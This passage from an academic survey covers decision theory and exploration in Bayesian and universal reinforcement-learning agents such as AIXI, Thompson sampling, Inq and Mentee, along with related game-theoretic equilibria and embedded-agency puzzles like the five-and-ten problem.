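The two theories differ only in whether the action changes the belief about the hidden state s. If s is which of the two lever hypotheses is true, the probability that pulling right gives a reward is 10% under evidential theory and 50% under causal theory.

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem. An agent can take a closed box alone or take it together with an open box that contains $1,000. The closed box contains a million dollars if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing if the predictor expected it to take both. Suppose the predictor is right 99% of the time and the closed box is as likely to be full as empty. For an evidential agent, taking only the closed box has an expected value of $990,000 and taking both has an expected value of $11,000, so it takes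 only the closed box. For a causal agent, the expected values are $500,000 and $501,000, so it takes both. An evidential agent takes only the closed box as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

Everitt and colleagues balance this with a case that favours causal theory. A parasite infects half of all agents and raises their probability of petting a kitten from 20% to 80%. Petting has a utility of 1, and having the parasite has a utility of −10. Petting doesn't cause infection, so a causal agent values it at −4, compared with −5 for leaving the kitten alone. An evidential agent treats petting as a sign of infection and values it at −7, compared with −2, so it leaves the kitten alone even though petting would do no harm. Everitt and colleagues judge the theories by how much utility agents end up with, and conclude that neither is the final answer.

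When an agent acts over several steps, evidential decision theory has two versions. The *action-evidential* version updates only on the next action, while the *policy-evidential* version updates on everything the agent plans to do. Suppose the agent can first pay 4 for a cure. Without the cure, a healthy agent always meets a kitten, but an infected agent meets one only 20% of the time. An action-evidential agent values going without the cure at about −4.3, so it pays. A policy-evidential agent knows that it would not pet a kitten if it met one, and it treats this as evidence that it is healthy before any kitten appears. It therefore values going without the cure at about −3.5 and doesn't pay.

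Causal decision theory has only one version, because a causal agent learns nothing about the hidden state from its own plans. Joint AIXI is close to action-evidential decision theory. Wyeth and Hutter call its decision rule somewhat short-sighted, because the agent plans ahead without treating its intended later actions as evidence.

Evidential and causal agents agree once percepts have revealed the hidden state. If an evidential agent can look into the closed box first, it will take both boxes whatever it sees. It therefore assigns a value of $501,000 to looking and $990,000 to not looking, so it prefers not to look. Similarly, the reweighting in the joint mixture matters only where percepts have not already settled which hypothesis is right. An agent that never pulls the right lever gets no percepts about it, so the reweighting can still change its beliefs about that lever.

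A universal prior always contains such links between actions and environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* proves this for mixtures over programs that generate actions and percepts together. If an agent's program takes 1,000 bits and the environment contains a second agent, the description of a world where both run the same program includes those bits only once. The prior therefore gives more weight to worlds with similar agents than to worlds with equally complicated but unrelated ones. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. An evidential agent playing against a copy of itself expects the copy to make the same choice, so it cooperates.

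Causal theory has its own difficulty, because its answer depends on what the modeller counts as part of the hidden state. In the lever example, the modeller could replace the two hypotheses with a single one that flips a coin at the start to decide between them. The probability of every history stays the same, so an evidential agent still assigns a 10% probability to a reward for pulling right. But there is now only one hidden state, so causal theory's answer changes from 50% to 10%. Everitt and colleagues note that there is no general principle for deciding which uncertainty belongs in the hidden state.

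Wyeth and Hutter describe a third mixture that combines both approaches. It uses each hypothesis in M only to predict percepts from the history and the latest action, and updates each hypothesis's weight only on how well it predicted past percepts. Suppose the two lever hypotheses start with a weight of 25% each and the coin-flipping hypothesis starts with 50%. The probability of a reward for pulling right is then 0.25 × 0 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1, or 30%.

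This mixture dominates both the joint mixture's percept predictions and ξ, so the bound of about k ln 2 on errors along the actions taken also applies to it. However, its percept probabilities are ratios of quantities that a program can approximate only from below, and a program may not be able to approximate such ratios from below.

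## Agents that never correct a belief about an untried action

An agent that wants reward avoids actions it believes are bad, so it misses the evidence that could correct the belief. Economists studied this problem before AIXI existed. In *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, Rothschild (1974) considered a seller who doesn't know how demand depends on price and can find out only by trying different prices. The title compares the seller to a gambler choosing between two slot machines.

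### Giving up on a good option

In a simplified version, an agent repeatedly chooses between two options. The safe option always pays 0.45. The risky option pays either 1 or 0, and it is either good, paying 1 with probability 0.7, or bad, paying 1 with probability 0.3. The agent initially thinks good and bad are equally likely, but the option is in fact good.

At first, the risky option has an expected payoff of 0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.5, so an agent that maximises its next payoff tries it. Each success multiplies the odds that the option is good by 7/3, and each failure multiplies them by 3/7. Once failures exceed successes by one, the odds are 3 to 7, a probability of 30%. The expected payoff is then 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, which is below the safe option's 0.45, so the agent switches. The safe option's payoffs carry no information about the risky one, so the agent's belief stays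 at 30% forever.

To find how often this happens, follow the number of successes minus the number of failures. It goes up by one with probability 0.7 and down by one with probability 0.3. Let h be the probability that it ever falls one below its starting point. Either the first step goes down, or it goes up and the count must then fall by one twice, each time with probability h. Hence

$$h=0.3+0.7\,h^2,$$

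which has the solutions 1 and 3/7. The count rises by 0.4 per step on average, so it has some chance of never falling below its starting point, which rules out 1. The agent therefore abandons the good option with probability 3/7, or about 43%. From then on it loses 0.25 per round on average.

The agent's 30% is nevertheless the right probability for its evidence. If the option is bad, the count drifts downwards and the agent is certain to give up. So if half of all such agents face a good option and half a bad one, the share of good options among the abandoned ones is

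$$\frac{0.5\times 3/7}{0.5\times 3/7+0.5\times 1}=0.3 .$$

An agent that also cares about later payoffs keeps trying longer, because what it learns now can improve its later choices. If it values each payoff 1% less than the one before, it should give up once failures exceed successes by five. Its probability of abandoning the good option is then lower, but still $(3/7)^5$, or about 1.4%. Rothschild showed that even a seller who follows the optimal policy may never learn the true demand.

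### What an agent learns about its own policy

After switching, the agent expects 0.45 per round and gets 0.45 per round, so it is right about the results of its own behaviour. This is an instance of a general theorem. The *value* of a policy π in an environment ν after a history h, written $V_\nu^\pi(h)$, is the expected sum of future rewards, with later rewards discounted and the total scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let ξ be a Bayesian mixture over a countable class of environments that includes the true one, μ. If the agent follows π, then with probability one

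$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\;\to\;0,$$

where $h_t$ is the history before step t. This property is called *on-policy value convergence*. Hutter proved in 2005 that the gap tends to zero on average, and *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves that it does so with probability one. The thesis also proves the same for an agent that uses a single environment at a time, chosen for its short description and good fit to the history.

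The proof combines dominance with merging. When the agent follows a given policy, ξ gives every complete history at least w(μ) times its true probability, where w(μ) is the starting weight of the true environment μ. By the merging theorem, the probabilities that ξ and μ give to all future events eventually become close. A value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so if the two probabilities of every event differ by at most 0.01, the values also differ by at most 0.01.

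For a different policy $\tilde\pi$, the same proof gives convergence only along the histories that occur when the agent follows $\tilde\pi$. To see what can go wrong along the agent's actual history h, write the mixture's estimate as an average over environments:

$$V_\xi^{\tilde\pi}(h)=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h)\,V_\nu^{\tilde\pi}(h).$$

Here w(ν | h) is the weight of ν after the history h. Environments that predict the same percepts for the actions taken keep their relative weights, as the 12-bit and 14-bit programs for the two levers did, even if they give $\tilde\pi$ very different values. In the example with the risky option, the good and bad environments keep weights of 0.3 and 0.7 through any number of safe choices. The agent's estimate of the value of always choosing the risky option therefore stays at 0.42, although the true value is 0.7.

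If an overestimate makes another policy look best, the agent tries that policy and discovers the error. But an underestimate can last, because it keeps the agent from trying the policy.

### The dogmatic prior

The agent in the example had a sensible prior and bad luck. A universal prior can also produce a lasting false belief without any bad luck, as Leike and Hutter show in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. Their theorem concerns universal mixtures in which actions are inputs, as in AIXI. Let π be any computable policy, ξ any such mixture, and ε any positive number. Then there is another universal mixture ξ′ with the following property. After every history h that is consistent with π and satisfies

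$$V_\xi^\pi(h)>\varepsilon,$$

the action that π prescribes is the only optimal action according to ξ′.

AIXI with the mixture ξ′ therefore follows π as long as π's expected value under ξ exceeds ε. Leike and Hutter call ξ′ a *dogmatic prior*, because π can be an arbitrary rule of conduct.

The construction uses an environment ν that behaves exactly as ξ predicts while the agent follows π. After the first action that departs from π, ν gives a reward of 0 forever. The new mixture is

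$$\xi'=\tfrac12\,\nu+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi .$$

It is universal for the same reasons as the mixture $M_b$ built earlier.

ν and ξ give the same probability to everything the agent observes while it follows π, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 to ε however long the history becomes. An action that departs from π is worth 0 under ν and at most 1 under ξ, so its value under ξ′ is at most ε/(1+ε), which is less than ε. Following π is worth at least $V_\xi^\pi(h)$, which is more than ε, so the agent never departs from π.

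Suppose ε is 0.01 and π always pulls the left lever, which gives a reward of 0.45. Then AIXI values the right lever at less than 0.01 and never pulls it, even if it would give a reward of 1 every time. On-policy value convergence still holds, so AIXI learns the left lever's value exactly. ξ and ξ′ make the same forecasts along the actual history and disagree only about histories that never occur, as do the predictors $M_1$ and $M_0$ after a run of zeros.

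The universal machine used for ξ′ need not look contrived. It can run programs for the original machine with about $-\log_2\varepsilon$ extra bits, which is seven bits if ε is 0.01. Hutter's standard for a reasonable machine allows 64. Running the new machine's programs on the original machine also takes extra bits, which include a description of π. That description is short if π is a simple rule like "always pull left".

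Such a prior can make AIXI predict worse than random guessing. Suppose AIXI earns 1 for each bit it predicts correctly and 0 for each bit it gets wrong, and π gets only every third bit right. A dogmatic AIXI earns 1/3 per bit on average, while random guessing would earn 1/2. AIXI may be nearly certain that its next answer will earn nothing, but it still gives that answer because it expects the other one to end all future reward. If AIXI looks only one step ahead, it does learn to predict well. When π gives the wrong answer, the expected next reward is close to zero, so AIXI would give up little expected reward by departing from π.

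Leike and Hutter also construct an *indifference prior* for an agent that cares only about its first m steps. The prior's universal machine first reads m random bits, which determine which of the agent's actions to swap. Averaged over these bits, the percepts do not depend on the actions, so every policy looks equally good to the agent. This remains true throughout the m steps, even if the agent pulls both levers and gets different rewards. The machine is unnatural because every program on it is longer than m bits, and it works for only one value of m.

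### What remains of AIXI's optimality

Changing the universal machine changes the bound on a predictor's total error only by a constant. Leike and Hutter show that AIXI's performance has no similar guarantee. For any computable policy, some universal mixture makes AIXI perform almost exactly like that policy in every environment. They set ε low enough to cover every history up to some distant step, and discounting makes the rewards after that step negligible.

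This undermines an earlier claim that AIXI is the most intelligent agent possible. Shane Legg and Hutter defined an agent's intelligence as its value averaged over all computable environments, with more weight on simpler ones. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, but only if the same universal machine determines both its prior and these weights. If the machines differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible.

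The test can also be set up so that a given AIXI scores badly. Suppose 99.9% of the weight is on an environment where AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever and any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.999. With a suitable machine, an agent that does nothing scores almost as high as any agent can.

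AIXI is also *Pareto optimal*, which means that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. But Leike and Hutter prove that every policy has this property in the class of all computable environments. If two policies choose different actions after some history, then for either policy there is an environment that produces that history and then gives reward 1 forever after that policy's action and 0 forever after the other's. Each policy therefore does better than the other in some environment.

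Hutter had already written in 2009 that AIXI lacked a convincing notion of optimality. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a theory of intelligence relative to the choice of universal machine. But a Bayesian agent does learn to act optimally if the environment has finitely many states, the agent always returns to each of them whatever it does, and it looks further and further ahead as it ages.

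A commenter on *Versions of AIXI can be arbitrarily stupid*, a blog post about the dogmatic prior, blames the prior rather than the agent, arguing that an agent with a good prior would explore as much as it should and that forcing an agent with a bad prior to explore might not help enough. This is a fair answer to the dogmatic prior, which somebody has to construct on purpose. It also fits the agent with the risky option, which had a sensible prior and did the best it could with it if only the next payoff counted. But a good prior in this sense makes the agent do well on average over the environments it considers possible, which doesn't ensure that it learns to act well in each of them.

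### Why no prior is enough

A policy is *asymptotically optimal* if its value gets arbitrarily close to the best achievable value in every environment of a class. At each step, both values are measured from the history the agent has reached, so past mistakes that it can no longer undo don't count. Laurent Orseau proved in 2010 that neither AIXI nor any other Bayesian agent with a fixed prior is asymptotically optimal in the class of all computable environments. His result holds for every prior that gives each computable environment a positive weight, not just for specially constructed ones like the dogmatic prior.

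The proof in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* starts with an environment μ in which the left lever always gives a reward of 1/2. Pulling the right lever begins a long period without reward, after which the agent returns to the levers. The period is longer for later pulls, so a right pull at step t leaves at most 1/t of the possible value.

Suppose the agent pulled the right lever infinitely often. The true value of its policy at those moments would tend to zero, and so would the agent's estimate of it, by on-policy value convergence. But the agent gives μ a weight of at least w(μ), because μ is deterministic and has predicted every percept correctly. Pulling left forever is worth 1/2 in μ, so the agent's estimate for the best policy can never fall below w(μ)/2. This is a contradiction, so the agent never pulls the right lever again after some step $t_0$.

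Suppose a second environment is identical to μ until $t_0$, after which the right lever always gives reward 1. The agent has the same experiences in both environments, so it keeps pulling left here too. It gets 1/2 per step forever, when it could get 1.

Orseau calls this the *good enough effect*. The agent eventually judges its current policy good enough and expects further exploration to lose more reward than it gains. On-policy value convergence contributes to this because an agent that correctly predicts how much reward it would lose by exploring has a reason to stop.

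The result does not show that the agent makes an error by its own standards. Both the step $t_0$ and the environment in which the agent fails depend on the agent's prior. The agent assigns that environment positive probability, but too little for checking to increase its expected reward. An agent that must eventually do well in every computable environment has to explore more than a Bayesian agent would.

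### Players who never test each other

Game theorists found the same structure among people who learn about one another. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to what the others would actually do, including in situations that never arise. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1993) relaxed this requirement. In a self-confirming equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to that player's beliefs, which need to be correct only about the play that actually occurs. Players who repeat such an equilibrium never see anything that contradicts their beliefs.

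For example, suppose Ann and Ben run a business that earns each of them 1 per year. If either sues to dissolve it, a judge awards 3 to one partner and nothing to the other, without knowing who sued. The judge earns the same fee whoever wins. Each partner is sure that the judge would favour the other. Neither sues, so both are right about everything that happens, and neither finds out what the judge would do.

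At least one of the partners is wrong, and the business survives only because of such errors. Let p be the probability that the judge would favour Ann. If both partners knew p, Ann would sue whenever 3p is greater than 1, and Ben would sue whenever 3(1 − p) is greater than 1. For every p, at least one of these inequalities holds, so no Nash equilibrium keeps the business together.

Levine and Fudenberg also stated theorems giving conditions on beliefs under which a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as some Nash equilibrium. Kamada's *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium* (2010) gave a counterexample to one of these theorems.

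In *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium*, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer (1993) considered players who repeat a game forever and update their beliefs about one another by Bayes' rule. If their initial beliefs are compatible with the strategies the others really use, they learn to predict the future play of the game accurately. Like its counterpart, on-policy value convergence, this result covers only the play that occurs, not the replies to moves that nobody makes.

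Such learning can end in what Kalai and Lehrer, in *Subjective Equilibrium in Repeated Games*, call a *subjective equilibrium*. Each player responds optimally to their own beliefs, and those beliefs give the correct probabilities for the actual play, so new observations can only reinforce them. Kalai and Lehrer show that if all players can see one another's actions, they behave nearly as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

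The players' beliefs may still be far from the truth. Suppose the judge could see who had sued and always ruled against that partner. Ann's and Ben's fears would then both be correct, and not suing would be part of a Nash equilibrium. The partners therefore behave as they would in a Nash equilibrium, even if they are wrong about how the real judge would rule.

The concept also applies to a single player. *Subjective Games and Equilibria* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) includes the example of a gambler facing several slot machines. The agent that settled for 0.45 is in a subjective equilibrium of this kind, because its choice is optimal given its belief and the payoffs it sees are exactly what it expects.

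Players who know something about the other players' motives can sometimes correct a belief about an untried action without trying it. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine developed a stricter version of self-confirming equilibrium in which players use their knowledge of one another's payoffs to predict replies they have never seen. If the judge gained from ruling for Ann, and Ann knew this, she would expect to win and would sue. The original concept puts no such restrictions on beliefs, as Fudenberg and Kamada (2015) point out, so observed play alone cannot supply them.

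Governments can make the same mistake as Ann and Ben. *Self confirming equilibrium and Lucas critique* uses "superstition" for a false belief about play that never occurs, and applies the idea to economic policy. A government may estimate how people behave under its present policy and assume that they would behave the same way under another. The estimate can be accurate while the policy stays the same and still lead the government to adopt a bad new policy.

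## What exploration can and cannot repair

An agent can correct a false belief about an untried action by trying that action, even if it looks worse than the alternatives. How often the agent must do this depends on the standard it has to meet, and some standards require experiments that it may not survive.

### Strong and weak optimality

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) distinguishes two versions of asymptotic optimality. The *strong* version requires the gap between the value of the agent's policy and the best achievable value to tend to zero. The *weak* version requires only the average gap over all steps so far to tend to zero. Suppose one lever always gives a reward of 1, the other always gives 0, and each reward counts 10% less than the one before. An agent that pulls the bad lever only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on has a gap of at least 0.1 at each of those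 steps, but its average gap tends to zero because those steps become rarer.

No deterministic policy is strongly optimal in all computable environments. The proof resembles Orseau's for Bayesian agents. Suppose going up always gives a reward of 1/2 and going down always gives 0. With the same discounting, three downs in a row reduce the agent's value by about 27%, so a strongly optimal agent must stop making such runs after some step T. A second environment is identical except that after three downs in a row following T, every later down gives a reward of 1. The agent never makes that run, so it gets at most 1/2, although going down forever would have a value of $0.9^3$, or about 0.73.

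Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal policy for deterministic environments. It acts as if the true environment were the first one on a fixed list that fits the history. At step n, with probability 1/n, it also starts a burst of about log n random actions. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so the agent starts infinitely many bursts, but the share of time it spends in them tends to zero. Suppose the environment it assumes is wrong in a way that loses reward over the next ten steps. With two actions, a burst has a 1 in 1,024 chance of following the best course and exposing the error, so some burst eventually does.

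The bursts of exploration must lengthen as the agent looks further ahead. If its horizon grows in proportion to its age, it may have to explore from step 1,000 to step 2,000 to find a late reward. Lattimore and Hutter show that for one discount function with such a horizon, no policy is even weakly optimal. No computable deterministic policy is weakly optimal under any discounting, because a computable environment can run the policy's program and reward only the actions the policy doesn't choose.

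An agent can also explore at a constant rate. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) describes an agent that predicts its own future reward after each possible action, usually takes the action with the highest prediction, and otherwise picks at random. For any positive number, suitable settings eventually keep the agent's gap below it, provided that its hypotheses include the true distribution of its own rewards. Random choice helps because it makes on-policy convergence cover the forecasts for every action. If the agent explores 10% of the time and has two actions, each has a probability of at least 5% at every step. If the overall forecasting error is 0.001, the error about either action is then at most 0.02, even for the action the agent does not take. However, these forecasts assume that the agent returns to its own policy afterwards. Kim and Lee prove that it need not become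 optimal along histories that another policy would produce.

### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, directs exploration towards actions that might be best. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) analyses a version in which the agent draws one environment at random, using its current weights as probabilities. The agent follows the best policy for that environment long enough to cover most of its discounted future, then updates the weights and draws again.

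The agent that gave up on a good risky option still assigned it a 30% chance of being good. With Thompson sampling, it would keep choosing that option 30% of the time, and the payoffs would gradually raise its belief that the option is good.

Leike and colleagues prove that the expected gap tends to zero in every environment of a countable class. With probability one, the weight of the true environment doesn't tend to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it and learns what its best policy yields. If another environment wrongly predicts a higher reward, the agent eventually draws that one too, tries its best policy and finds that the reward is lower than predicted.

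The guarantee falls short of strong optimality. In one example, an agent must give up a reward of 1/2 to check whether taking two unusual actions in a row has started to produce a reward. When it checks, it commits to both actions, even though it would do better to turn back after the first. With 10% discounting, continuing is worse than turning back by at least 0.045, and this happens infinitely often.

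Thompson sampling corrects beliefs about policies that might be best, but it may leave wrong beliefs about other policies. Suppose an agent knows that the left lever gives a reward of 0.5, but doesn't know whether the right one gives 0.2 or 0.4. Left is best either way, so the agent never pulls the right lever and never learns its reward. The agent loses no reward by not knowing, but its answers to questions about the right lever would still be unreliable.

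Thompson sampling can also explore too much. In another of Leike and colleagues' examples, one known lever gives a reward slightly below 1, one of n others gives exactly 1, and the rest give nothing. If n is 100 and the known lever gives 0.999, an agent that always pulls it loses a total reward of 0.1 over 100 steps. Thompson sampling loses about 50 while it searches for the lever that gives 1.

### Exploring to gain information

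An agent can instead seek out whatever would change its beliefs most. The *information gain* from extending a history h to h′ measures how far the weights move:

$$IG=\sum_\nu w(\nu\mid h')\,\log_2\frac{w(\nu\mid h')}{w(\nu\mid h)} .$$

In the earlier example with a 12-bit and a 14-bit program, the agent thought the right lever had an 80% chance of giving a reward. Pulling it would show which program is correct, so the expected information gain is 0.72 bits. Pulling the left lever has an expected gain of zero because both programs predict the same result.

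*Universal knowledge-seeking agents for stochastic environments* (Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter, 2013) studies an agent whose only goal is to gain information, and shows that it learns to predict the consequences of actions it does not take. If the agent's hypotheses still made different predictions about some course of action, the agent could expect to learn from following it and would have a reason to do so. These opportunities run out, because an agent whose prior has an entropy of 10 bits can expect to gain at most 10 bits over its lifetime.

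Noise does not distract this agent. When the agent already knows a coin's odds, another flip is unpredictable but does not change its weights. Orseau said in MIRI's *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013) that an earlier version might watch a detuned television forever, because it mistook unpredictable pictures for information.

*When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) compares such rewards on a machine with an alarm that either rings once, at an unknown time, or never rings. At startup the agent must choose permanently between inspecting the machine, which reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, and keeping a display that shows random digits by a known rule. An agent that seeks surprising observations chooses the display, and so does one that seeks *empowerment*, the influence of its actions on what it later observes.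 *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) proposes a related quantity as a drive to explore for agents that approximate AIXI. The result is a warning for that proposal, though Viteri and colleagues tested a different definition of empowerment.

An agent that seeks information inspects if it discounts later gains. Without discounting, it is indifferent, because either choice yields two bits of information in the long run. After a long silence, an agent that skips the inspection becomes nearly certain that the alarm will never ring, but it cannot rule out a later ring at any finite time.

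### A strong guarantee for a random agent

The impossibility proof for strong optimality does not apply to randomized policies, because such a policy can explore infinitely often even as its probability of exploring tends to zero. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, used this to build Inq, short for "Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner". Its value approaches the best achievable value with probability one in every computable environment, including random ones, as long as its planning horizon does not keep growing.

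Inq considers *expeditions* of every length m, where an expedition is the m-step course of action with the highest expected information gain. At each step it follows a given expedition with a probability proportional to that gain, up to a limit of $1/(m^2(m+1))$, and otherwise maximises expected reward. It decides afresh at every step whether to continue. Even if the probability is at its limit at every step, Inq completes a three-step expedition with probability $(1/36)^3$, or about 1 in 47,000. Long expeditions are rarely completed, but an agent that committed to them would lower its value every time it started one.

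Suppose Inq kept finding ten-step expeditions with an expected information gain of at least 0.01 bits. Each time, it would have at least some fixed chance of completing the expedition, so its total expected gain would be infinite. This is impossible because its prior has finite entropy. (The usual weights $2^{-K(\nu)}$ can have infinite entropy, so Cohen and colleagues use slightly smaller weights for complex environments.) The expected gain from the most informative expedition of each length therefore approaches zero. No other plan of that length has a higher expected gain, so Inq's forecasts for all of them converge to the truth.

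The theorem covers many actions that Inq never takes. At a late step, Inq has nearly correct beliefs about what would follow from any plan for the next ten steps. But the plans all start from the history Inq has reached, so the theorem doesn't cover what would have happened after a different action a thousand steps earlier. The theorem also applies to each plan length separately. Beliefs about the next ten steps and the next million both converge, but at any given time the beliefs about the next million may still be far off. Cohen and colleagues tentatively suspect that no agent with an ever-growing horizon can be strongly optimal in all computable environments.

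### Trying everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) then showed a drawback of such a guarantee in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*. They consider any event an agent might cause, such as its own destruction. The event is *accessible infinitely often* if some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed, computable course of action would cause the event with at least some fixed probability. Their main assumption, "No Heaven", is that the true environment never lets the agent's value approach the maximum. Then, with probability one, a strongly optimal agent either causes the event or reaches a point after which the event is no longer accessible in this sense.

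To see why, suppose an agent keeps coming back to a cliff and has jumped three times without serious harm. Some computable environment matches the agent's own until the fourth jump, after which every reward is the maximum forever. If the agent never jumped again, its experience would fit that environment, and it would fall short of the best value there by a fixed amount every time it passed the cliff. A strongly optimal agent must do well in that environment too, so it jumps a fourth time. The same argument applies to every later jump.

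If each jump has a 1% chance of destroying the agent, it survives 100 jumps with probability 37% and 1,000 jumps with probability 0.004%. Weakly optimal agents also try everything infinitely often in situations that make up a lasting share of their time, so a similar result applies to them.

The agent can escape destruction only if destruction stops being accessible. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because a person or an autopilot that can no longer destroy itself has lost most of its ordinary abilities. The term would not suit a chess program, which could never destroy itself. The theorem also does not specify when destruction would occur.

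As a child, one of the researchers wondered whether he could fly by jumping from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, though he might have been missing something wonderful every day. An agent that must do well in every computable environment has to find out whether it can fly.

AIXI stops exploring once it is certain enough, as *From AGI to ASI* (2026) notes. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 1/2. A second action either never gives a reward or gives a reward of 1 from some unknown step onward. With 10% discounting, trying the second action at the start raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to at least 0.5875. After a failed try at step 100, the chance that the second action will ever give a reward is 1 in 103, and another try has an expected value below 0.46. Given the self-destruction result, Cohen and colleagues consider it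 reasonable for the agent to stop exploring.

### Choices that come only once

A *trap* is a situation that permanently prevents the agent from reaching what it could reach before. Asymptotic optimality does not penalize mistakes the agent can no longer undo, so an agent that destroyed itself at the first step would still be asymptotically optimal.

*Regret* is a stricter measure, which compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy would have earned from the beginning. Suppose there are two doors, and whichever the agent opens locks behind it. One leads to a reward of 1 at every step forever and the other to nothing, but the agent can't tell which is which until it has gone through. If it opens the left door with probability p, its expected regret after a million steps is p million if the right door is the good one and (1 − p) million if the left door is, so it is at least half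 a million in one of the two cases. Leike and colleagues show that Thompson sampling's average regret per step does tend to zero if the agent can recover from its mistakes and the discounting meets certain conditions.

Exploration sometimes cannot reveal what would have followed a different action. In an example from Viteri and colleagues, the agent's first action determines which of two unrelated bits it sees, and every later observation is 0. The agent can only guess the bit it hasn't seen. If it sees the first bit with probability s, its worst-case error is at least (1 − s)/2 for the first bit and s/2 for the second, so the two errors add up to at least one half whatever s is. Rewarding exploration cannot remove this limit, because no policy reveals both bits.

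### Asking a mentor

To keep an agent from destroying itself while exploring, Cohen and colleagues propose Mentee, an agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. Mentee is more likely to ask the mentor to choose its action when it expects to learn more from what the mentor does and what happens as a result. When it doesn't ask, it maximises expected reward. If its hypotheses include the true environment and the mentor's true policy, and its horizon doesn't keep growing, its value eventually at least matches that of the mentor's policy, and its probability of asking tends to zero.

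In one experiment, Mentee moved through a 10-by-10 grid where each cell had a 20% chance of holding a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor avoided traps but otherwise moved at random. Mentee asked for help on about 7% of steps and scored higher than Inq, Thompson sampling and its own mentor. The other learning agents explored until they fell into traps.

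Mentee's beliefs become correct about its own policy and the mentor's, but not about actions that both avoid. It can still destroy itself while pursuing reward if it wrongly believes that an action the mentor never takes is safe. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent by Vanessa Kosoy that rules this out by taking an action in a state only if it has seen the mentor take that action there. This works when there are finitely many states, but a general environment may never return to the same state.

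In later work, the agent asks for help in unfamiliar situations, so it must judge which past situations resemble the present one closely enough to act alone. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) gives conditions under which the total chance of catastrophe, not just the average per step, tends to zero. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) extends the approach to agents that must also earn reward. Under standard assumptions from online learning, the average regret per step tends to zero even though some mistakes are permanent, and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help also tends to zero.

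### The other action at the same moment

Any agent that learns about an action it didn't take relies on resemblance in this way. Suppose the right lever always pays 1. For each step n, another environment is identical except that the right lever pays 0 at step n. If the agent pulls left at step n, it never observes anything that distinguishes the two environments, so their relative weights never change, however often it pulls right later.

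The starting weights of all these exceptions sum to at most one, so the weight of an exception at step n tends to zero as n grows. This is why Inq can have nearly correct beliefs about an action it is about to reject, although the doubt for any particular step is permanent.

The results of pulling right at steps 999 and 1,001 are evidence about what pulling right would do at step 1,000 only if the agent's hypotheses treat the three steps alike. Similarly, a doctor who chooses between two treatments by coin flip can learn how each works for a certain kind of patient, but must still infer from other patients how a particular patient would have responded to the treatment they didn't get.

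## Agents that can predict their own choice

The agents discussed so far are separate from their environments, and nothing in the environment computes their actions. But a robot's control program runs on a computer inside the world the robot is trying to predict. A good enough model of that world also predicts the robot's actions, so an *embedded agent* like this may know what it will do before it has finished comparing its options.

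An agent that knows what it will choose has trouble evaluating its other options. A Bayesian agent usually values an action by conditioning on it, which means dividing the probability of "this action and a good outcome" by the probability of the action. If the agent is certain it will do something else, it divides zero by zero, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the problems such agents face. The same problem arose with the all-zero source when predicting what follows a 1. Kusum allows a conditional probability to take any value after a history of probability zero, because that value doesn't affect the probability of any history.

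A universal predictor gives every finite history a positive probability, so conditioning on an unlikely action never means dividing by zero. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) makes this point about a predictor that also predicts the agent's own actions. But what it predicts after an unexpected action depends on the hypotheses that allow for that action, and these may be odd. Suppose an agent almost always takes the left of two paths. It gives a probability of one in a million to a cosmic ray damaging its circuits and sending it right, and one in a billion to going right on purpose. Given that it goes right, it therefore assigns a probability of 99.9% to being damaged. A damaged agent is likely to come to harm, so the agent expects the right path to end badly even if it is the better one. The paper leaves open what happens to such beliefs as the agent learns and the probability of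 an action gets very close to zero.

### The five-and-ten problem

In the *five-and-ten problem*, an agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. Demski and Garrabrant analyse a version in which the agent and its universe are both short programs that can refer to each other's code. The universe pays out whatever the agent takes. The agent spends some time searching for proofs of statements of the form "if the agent takes 5, it gets x, and if it takes 10, it gets y". If it proves such a statement with x greater than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

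One would expect the search to fail and the agent to take the $10. In fact, if the search is long enough, the agent always takes the $5. Let P be the statement "if the agent takes 5, it gets 5, and if it takes 10, it gets 0". In logic, an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false. Now suppose P has a proof that the agent can find:

- The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.
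- It gets $5, so the first half of P is true.
- It does not take the $10, so the second half of P is true as well, whatever amount it mentions.

So if P has a proof, P is true, and the agent can prove this conditional statement. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true" can also prove P. The agent therefore finds a proof of P and takes the $5.

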